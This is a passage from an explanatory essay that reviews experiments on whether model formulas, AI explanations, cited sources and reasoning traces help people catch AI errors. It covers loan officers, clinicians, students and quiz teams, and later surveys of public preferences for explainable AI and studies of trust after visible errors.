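Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People who saw the short formula gave the model about as much weight as people who used the long one without seeing it. This time, people who could see the formula were also no worse at correcting the model's price for the odd flats. Perhaps they had noticed the layout while they had nothing else to look at. But the improvement comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in training and in the numbers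 on the screen, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

The fourth experiment tested the overload account more directly. None of its 800 participants had to guess the model's prediction, and some saw a red warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again corrected the model less than people who could not, so anchoring on their own guesses could not have been the whole explanation. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the flat of 726 square feet. For an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a gap remained in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

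This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. If too many numbers were the problem, eight coefficients should have done more harm than two. People who saw the eight-coefficient formula did make the largest errors on ordinary flats, but the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's big mistakes. A pilot study suggests another explanation, that people who see the formula learn to price flats the way the model does and so are less likely to notice when it is wrong. In the pilot, people who could see the short formula began to give estimates close to the model's prediction before they had seen that prediction.

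The warning is a simple remedy, but it doesn't require an inspectable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second program could flag unusual cases, and it could do this just as well for an opaque model.

The visible formula did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the odd flats by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden model. They were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were pricing one flat after another. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma rule were also examining a model, not treating a patient. So these experiments are evidence against relying on officers to catch errors case by case, but not against having an auditor read the formula.

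### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI's help 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them judge its answers.

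Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer. About 100 people in each group completed the task.

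On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was better than either did alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. On the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

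The averages hid two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes about books without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

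The researchers also tried giving evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Explanations that a person wrote for the reviews did not help significantly either, although participants tended to rate these as more useful.

Professionals may behave differently from online workers judging beer reviews. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions, and some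 with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also got explanations in the form of images.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations seem to have recovered about two of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, but this could have been chance. The study's margin of error ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

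The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did show what was wrong. They explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, just as the explanation in the husky example highlighted the snow. To benefit from this, a clinician has to realise that a highlighted bone is a reason to distrust the prediction, and then work out the right diagnosis herself.

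Explanations may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without the AI, 87.7 per cent with its prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

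### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tasks, such as diagnoses and hotel reviews. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

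Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at identifying fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People identified fake reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. They classified the birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

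The bank is most likely to buy a tool that predicts default better than its officers do, but officers have tended to make such a tool's answers worse.

Some kinds of explanation may still help, despite the average result. The experiments varied enormously, and there were too few to test whether explanations help with some kinds of AI and not others. A follow-up on generative AI by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 newer papers and again finds that people with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. In these papers, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. But the analysis was exploratory, and the same pattern would have appeared if explanations had merely persuaded people to follow an AI that performed better than they did.

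### When an explanation lets someone check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify an AI system's answer. In the paper's example, a system reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares the path to the solution of a hard computational problem, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution may take a very long time, but checking one is quick.

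Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, including the one with flats. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with the AI did better than either alone even without the explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable, so the pattern is less impressive than a successful prediction would have been. Still, the pattern explains why a formula for house prices didn't help. The formula shows how the model got its answer but gives people no way to find out what the flat is worth.

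On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. A path through the maze proves that there is a way out, however the system found it. But a bad path doesn't prove that there is no way out, so a person who spots one still has to solve the maze. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases and accept that a faithful explanation may help someone repair the model.

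The loan tool's printout falls somewhere in between. The officer can verify the figures, but not the forecast that the applicant will default.

A verifiable explanation helps people catch errors only if they check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with an explanation against those of simply relying on the AI. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much people overrelied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and on the money at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions.

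A rough calculation shows what this account implies for the bank. Ignoring any right answers that the officer rejects, checking is worthwhile if:

chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking corrects it × value of the correction > cost of checking

If the tool is wrong 12 per cent of the time, checking corrects half of its mistakes, and each correction is worth €50, then checking gains €3 per application on average. A five-minute check costs €2.50 of an officer's time at €30 an hour, so she should check. If the tool is wrong only 8 per cent of the time, checking gains €2 and she should not. As the tool gets better, people have less reason to check it, and each remaining mistake is more likely to get through. The officer may also weigh her own interests instead of the bank's. If her manager rewards her for speed, she has good reason to accept the tool's output without checking it.

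The two accounts agree about mazes, where a drawn path makes checking possible and easy. They differ on what to do when explanations fail. Paying people more should help if they don't check because it isn't worth the effort, but not if the explanation gives them no way to check. Bansal and colleagues paid their reviewers a bonus for being right more than 90 per cent of the time, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Explanations still brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the reviewers lacked more than motivation.

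### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thought. They can ask users for their own judgement before revealing the AI's, make them wait for the answer, or show evidence for each option without recommending one. An officer who has to work out the debt ratio from the payslip before she sees the screen will get 31 per cent and be surprised by the tool's 43 per cent. She would notice the mistake equally well if an opaque tool printed only "refuse", although she would not know the source of the mistake.

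Such designs can make the work harder and slower. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues, designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance but demanded more effort, according to a summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Bansal and colleagues point out that delaying the AI's answer may also remove any gain in speed, which is often why an organisation wanted the tool. Some of their participants had used the highlighted words to get through the reviews faster. If forming her own view takes the officer an extra two minutes, the bank pays for about 33 more hours of work per thousand applications. It could save most of this by asking for a first judgement only on large loans or unusual cases.

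### Advice from photographs and specifications

In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues reported an experiment on a newer way to make AI judgements inspectable, by showing what the system concludes from each kind of data. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI model assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the technical specifications alone and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw written explanations and some saw both. Three car experts had decided which prices were reasonable, and the combined verdict agreed with them for 75 per cent of the cars.

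Showing people that the AI's verdicts from the photographs and the specifications disagreed made practically no difference to what they did, although the researchers had expected it to make them suspicious. Showing people that the verdicts agreed made them follow the AI more. They accepted 80 per cent of its right verdicts instead of 71 per cent, but they overruled only 25 per cent of its wrong ones instead of 37.5 per cent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was no more likely to be right when the separate verdicts agreed. Both separate verdicts also came from the same model, so neither was fully independent confirmation of the other.

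Mishra and colleagues measured "appropriate reliance", which in this experiment was simply the share of final decisions that were right.

| What people saw | Decisions that were right | Right verdicts accepted (*a*) | Wrong verdicts overruled (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Combined verdict, separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

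Decisions were right 63.1 per cent of the time with separate verdicts but no explanations, and 63.9 per cent of the time with explanations but no separate verdicts. Of the two, only explanations had a statistically significant effect overall.

People who saw everything made better decisions because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They were hardly any better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. They were 1.6 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one, compared with 1.4 times for people who saw only the combined verdict. Because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, that ratio had to be above 3 for people to do better than if they had accepted every verdict.

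## Do people catch more errors when a language model shows its reasons or sources?

A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences and link to pages that support them. Anyone who can read can follow an argument or open a link, so people might catch more errors here than they did with the formula for New York flats.

People accept many wrong answers from a language model even when it gives no reasons or sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers prepared the language model's replies so that half were wrong. When a wrong reply came with no reasons or sources, people gave the same wrong answer 78.2 per cent of the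 time.

That figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so many participants may have believed the wrong answer before they read it. Participants agreed with right answers shown without reasons or sources only 67.2 per cent of the time.

Other replies came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The explanations gave reasons for the answer but did not have to reflect how the model had reached it.

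| What people saw | Right answers kept (*a*) | Wrong answers corrected (*r*) | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources worked better, helping people keep more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones.

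Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that disproved this, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions seem to have helped people catch errors, although only three questions had them and those questions may have differed in other ways.

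### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Explanations worked much better in one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The participants were science and technology students. In two of the experiments they chose the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes, and in the other they answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test.

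The smallest experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students first solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

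The other two experiments had 20 students in each group. One group attempted the visual puzzles without help and got 24.6 per cent right. Every other group saw the AI's answers, either alone or with one kind of support. The AI was right on six of every ten questions.

| Task and support | Right answers kept (*a*) | Wrong answers corrected (*r*) | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
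| Visual puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, students who read explanations corrected fewer than half as many wrong answers as those who saw probabilities. But the differences between the groups in correcting wrong answers were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the groups differed in more than the kind of support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a network trained on such puzzles produced the probabilities. The researchers also chose a separate set of puzzles for each group so that each saw six right answers and four wrong ones. Some of the gap may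 exist because one group's wrong answers were easier to spot.

On the logic questions, students who read the AI's explanations were by far the most accurate group. Their lead over every other group was statistically significant, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. (The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one set was probably copied by mistake.) The experts' explanations came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations had not significantly improved accuracy.

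One reason the task matters so much is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a student can compare each claim with the passage. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to turn the words back into shapes. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the numbers.

Another likely reason is that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for different explanations in the two tasks. They asked only for the logic behind its choice on the visual puzzles, but for a brief comment on every option on the logic questions. A student who found its case against one of those options unconvincing therefore had another answer to consider.

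The probabilities also differed between the tasks. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a very high probability, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, because the task, the AI and the explanations all changed together.

Even the best of these results would not be enough for the bank. The students corrected almost as large a share of wrong answers as its officers needed to, but they kept only 89.2 per cent of the right ones, short of the 98 per cent needed. They were 4.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one, which is better than accepting every answer only if the AI is right less than about 81 per cent of the time. At the same rates, officers using the tool that is right 88 per cent of the time would lower accuracy to 84 per cent. They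 might reject fewer right answers if they knew the tool was accurate, but they might then correct fewer wrong ones too.

### Finding the faulty step

To repair a tool, someone has to locate the error as well as notice it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether 50 students could locate errors in reasoning traces from GPT-5. The problems involved arithmetic, logic, or facts from several documents. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the traces and asked students which step, if any, was wrong.

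| Format of the trace | Students who liked it best | Planted errors located, when students named a step | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| A template from earlier problems | 14% | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
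| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| No request for reasoning | 6% | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

Students did best with plain reasoning, both at locating errors and at avoiding false alarms. The format with a plan was slightly more popular, but students who used it often blamed the wrong step. Students most often said the format with smaller questions helped them evaluate a solution critically, but it led to the highest rate of false alarms.

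These percentages are based on few judgements. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent differ by three judgements. The 95.5 per cent figure excludes students who missed the planted error or could not say where it was. With them included, students located 21 of 24 errors in the plain traces, or 87.5 per cent. The errors also differed between formats, because in the problems based on documents Lim and colleagues planted them only in the smaller questions and the templates. The gap between plain reasoning and the format with a plan is the most convincing result, since it is large and not affected by this difference in errors.

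In every format, students noticed that something was wrong in more than nine out of ten faulty traces. They did far better than people in the other experiments, and the task probably explains much of the difference. They were asked directly for the faulty step, more than four in ten traces contained an error, and a typical trace had about four steps. Even so, only 10 of the 21 students who found the faulty step in a plain trace correctly identified the kind of error.

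Traces from reasoning models can be much longer. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) designed a tool for checking traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. They first surveyed nine experienced users, many of whom found such traces too long and repetitive. Several could not connect premises to conclusions when the model revised an earlier step.

Their tool splits a trace into steps, works out which earlier steps each one depends on, and looks for factual and logical errors. One example trace dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992, then subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find how long ago it was. The subtraction follows from the date, so a check of the logic alone would pass it, but a web search would show that the launch was in 1990. The tool also flags a claim when it finds no sources or the sources conflict, so a person still has to decide which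 flagged steps are wrong.

Another approach is to make the model write in shorter, clearer units. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models write self-contained steps, each with its goal and premises labelled. Users rated these traces as more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones. Given Lim's experiment, such ratings are weak evidence that people would find more errors.

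### When the reader likes the conclusion

Lim's students were checking problems with definite answers, but on a moral question readers may already have an opinion about the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one case, with a picture, a short story, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

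People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the intact cases, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses.

Readers' trust in the AI closely followed their agreement with its verdict (correlation 0.82). People who missed a planted error trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Agreement may make readers careless, but spotting a contradiction also gives someone good reason to trust the AI less and to doubt its verdict, which would produce much the same pattern.

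Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. People reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cases when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5 per cent when it used words such as "definitely" and "clear". These figures seem to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. The difference was largest when the reasoning had missing steps.

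Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six AI models, affecting roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the samples. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since people leave out obvious steps too, but others can matter a great deal. A model might recommend refusing a loan because the applicant's debts take 43 per cent of her salary, but leave out her income from a second job. The loan officer could check the debt and salary figures, find them correct, and still not know about the other income.

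In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income, a task similar to loan decisions. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it overdone.

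Explanations of such forecasts give people little to check. A student may have missed few classes but have parents who never finished school, and an explanation can include whichever fact supports the prediction. For the logic questions, however, a careful reader could work out the right answer from the passage.

### Do people open the sources?

Citations should help most when the reasons alone cannot settle a question, provided that people read the cited sources. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened at least one source in only 26 per cent of the cases that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time.

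When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who left the sources closed and 19.5 per cent when there were none. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long. They may have been more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. They still got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

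Unread citations made wrong answers look better supported. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for a wrong answer at 4.87 when they had sources but didn't open them, and at 4.16 on average when there were no sources. Those who opened a source rated it 4.08, though some of them may have opened it because the answer already looked weak. But several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources.

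Trusting a cited answer without opening the links is reasonable if models usually cite good sources. Kim and colleagues had looked through the sources in their study, but they point to earlier research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations. A reader who never opens a link gains as much confidence from an inaccurate citation as from a good one.

Whether a company should show only sources or add an explanation depends on how accurate its model is. People recovered from the model's wrong answers most often when they saw only sources, but they kept more of its right answers when they also saw an explanation. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, showing both would produce more right answers if the model was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. With a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would get 74 per cent of answers right with both and 69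 per cent with only sources. They would get 90 per cent right by accepting every answer, though people who knew the model was that accurate would presumably disagree with it less.

People read much more when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers with an AI's help. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and its degree of certainty, and could click to see two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

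Of these participants, 64 per cent opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened any. The task encouraged this, since people had five minutes for each claim and had to judge whether the AI's verdict was fit to publish. Explanations reduced reading. Of the people who saw a written explanation, 55 to 57 per cent opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw no explanation.

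Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong, and explanations made no significant difference. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better than participants in Kim's experiment did, but it is unclear how much the documents helped, because everyone in Warren and colleagues' study had access to them. Participants who did not use a wrong verdict had also not necessarily found the right answer, because they could choose "do more research", which is easier.

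The researchers had removed the publishers' names from the documents, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was. Some participants trusted documents that contained statistics. Unreliable documents can contain statistics too, so showing people the evidence doesn't mean they can judge it well.

### Quiz teams that missed good advice

Experienced quiz players more often made the opposite mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 players competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

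One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly guessed nitrogen. One AI system set out the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and suggested carbon, with 93 per cent confidence. The other suggested nitrogen, with 87 per cent confidence and a clear explanation. The team kept nitrogen as its answer.

The teams' first guesses were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two AI suggestions would have been right 77.6 per cent of the time. Teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped them. When their first guess was right, they switched to a wrong suggestion 1.7 per cent of the time.

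These players differed from the people in the other experiments. They knew the subject, wanted to win, had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and could discuss it with teammates. They also learned about their AI partners as they played. When the two systems disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later. Any of these factors could explain why wrong suggestions rarely misled them.

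The explanations may have contributed little to this result. An observer who studied recordings of the games found that teams cited an explanation in only 4.4 per cent of the decisions in which they revised a guess. They cited agreement between AI systems in 54.8 per cent and their own knowledge in 35.0 per cent. Agreement with an AI system could also mislead a team. When a team's first guess was wrong and one system gave the same answer, the team rejected the other system's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

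Gor and colleagues compared the explanations that players accepted with those that were right. Players favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was correct. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more often accepted and more often right, and teams that saw them were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong guess.

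## Do people prefer inspectable tools, and what does a visible error do to trust?

People may want explanations even if these often fail to help them catch errors. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain about their attitudes to explainable AI in seven studies. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, even if it was accurate. The typical rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole cases and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a person.

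In later studies, people thought explanations were more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was handing out something in short supply, such as a vaccine. The AI's accuracy mattered much less. When 261 Americans rated how important explanations were for AI models that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, the average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 at every level, and only slightly lower for the more accurate models.

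None of these people had to give anything up for an explanation. In two further studies, 1,456 people moved a slider between an accurate AI and an explainable one. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. These were the same situations in which people had most wanted an explanation.

This is weak evidence about the bank's choice between 92 and 88 per cent. The slider ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". Hardly anyone has a use for the second kind. Nussberger and colleagues also did not tell people what the AI had decided. Someone who imagines getting the vaccine may care less about the reasons than someone who imagines being refused it.

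The preference for accuracy was not strong either. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers probably favoured explanation. In the larger study, stakes and scarcity had extremely small effects.

### Juries and patients

People gave more varied answers when they had time to think and realistic systems to choose from. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four possible uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems.

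| Use | Less accurate than human experts, fully explained | As accurate as experts, partly explained | More accurate than experts, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

A wrong decision in criminal justice can also ruin a life, so high stakes can't be what separates the medical cases from the others. The jurors gave several other reasons. In recruitment, they saw little point in extra accuracy because there may be no single best person for a job. They thought explanations could help a rejected applicant do better next time, or show an offender what to work on. They also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias, which worried them much less in the medical cases.

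One group of jurors discussing strokes objected to the unexplained system because people "can't interrogate the system so can't improve the result", which is nearly the same as the argument that inspection helps people locate errors. Most jurors still voted for the unexplained system.

The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a transplant and from someone who supported stroke patients. In the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone the systems would judge. The recruitment result also depended heavily on one jury. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the partly explained system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three systems.

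A Danish survey from 2021 seems to contradict the juries on medicine. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital AI systems, then calculated how much each feature influenced their choices (*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*). A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8 per cent of the total weight, explanation for 27.3 per cent and performance for only 6.6 per cent.

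The main reason is probably that none of the systems was worse than a doctor; they ranged from "equally good" to "significantly better". If every car in a showroom costs between €20,000 and €20,500, buyers will choose by colour or comfort even if they care about price. Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

Their detailed results fit the juries better than the percentages suggest. They gave each feature a score, and the scores for a system's features add up to its overall appeal:

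| System | Explanation score | Performance score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains as well as a doctor, performs equally well | 1.11 | −0.32 | 0.79 |
| Explains less well than a doctor, performs equally well | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| Explains nothing, performs significantly better | −0.84 | 0.27 | −0.57 |

People strongly preferred an explanation as good as a doctor's. But if they could get only a poorer one, they were about equally happy with better performance and no explanation. A doctor's explanation is a modest standard, since doctors do not usually take patients through every detail of a diagnosis.

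### Trust after a visible error

People are often willing to follow an algorithm before they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although they could not see how the algorithm worked.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. In three of their five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Some had first seen the model's earlier forecasts next to the true results.

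Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the first task and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the second. Participants who saw both the model's and the human forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 per cent of them had seen it do better. In the first study, seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

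This is a problem for a hospital that hopes to persuade doctors to trust an opaque tool by showing them its track record. However, Dietvorst and colleagues showed people forecasts one at a time, and a summary such as "right 92 per cent of the time" might have a different effect.

The participants knew which information the model used and that thoughtful analysts had built it, but they did not see its formula. They could therefore tell that a forecast was wrong, but not why. An inspectable tool might lose even more trust after an error, because its mistakes can look foolish. An officer who sees that a tool has swapped two digits may wonder what else it gets wrong. Alternatively, knowing the cause might reassure her that the mistake was limited.

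In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in three studies that university students who saw an automated aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

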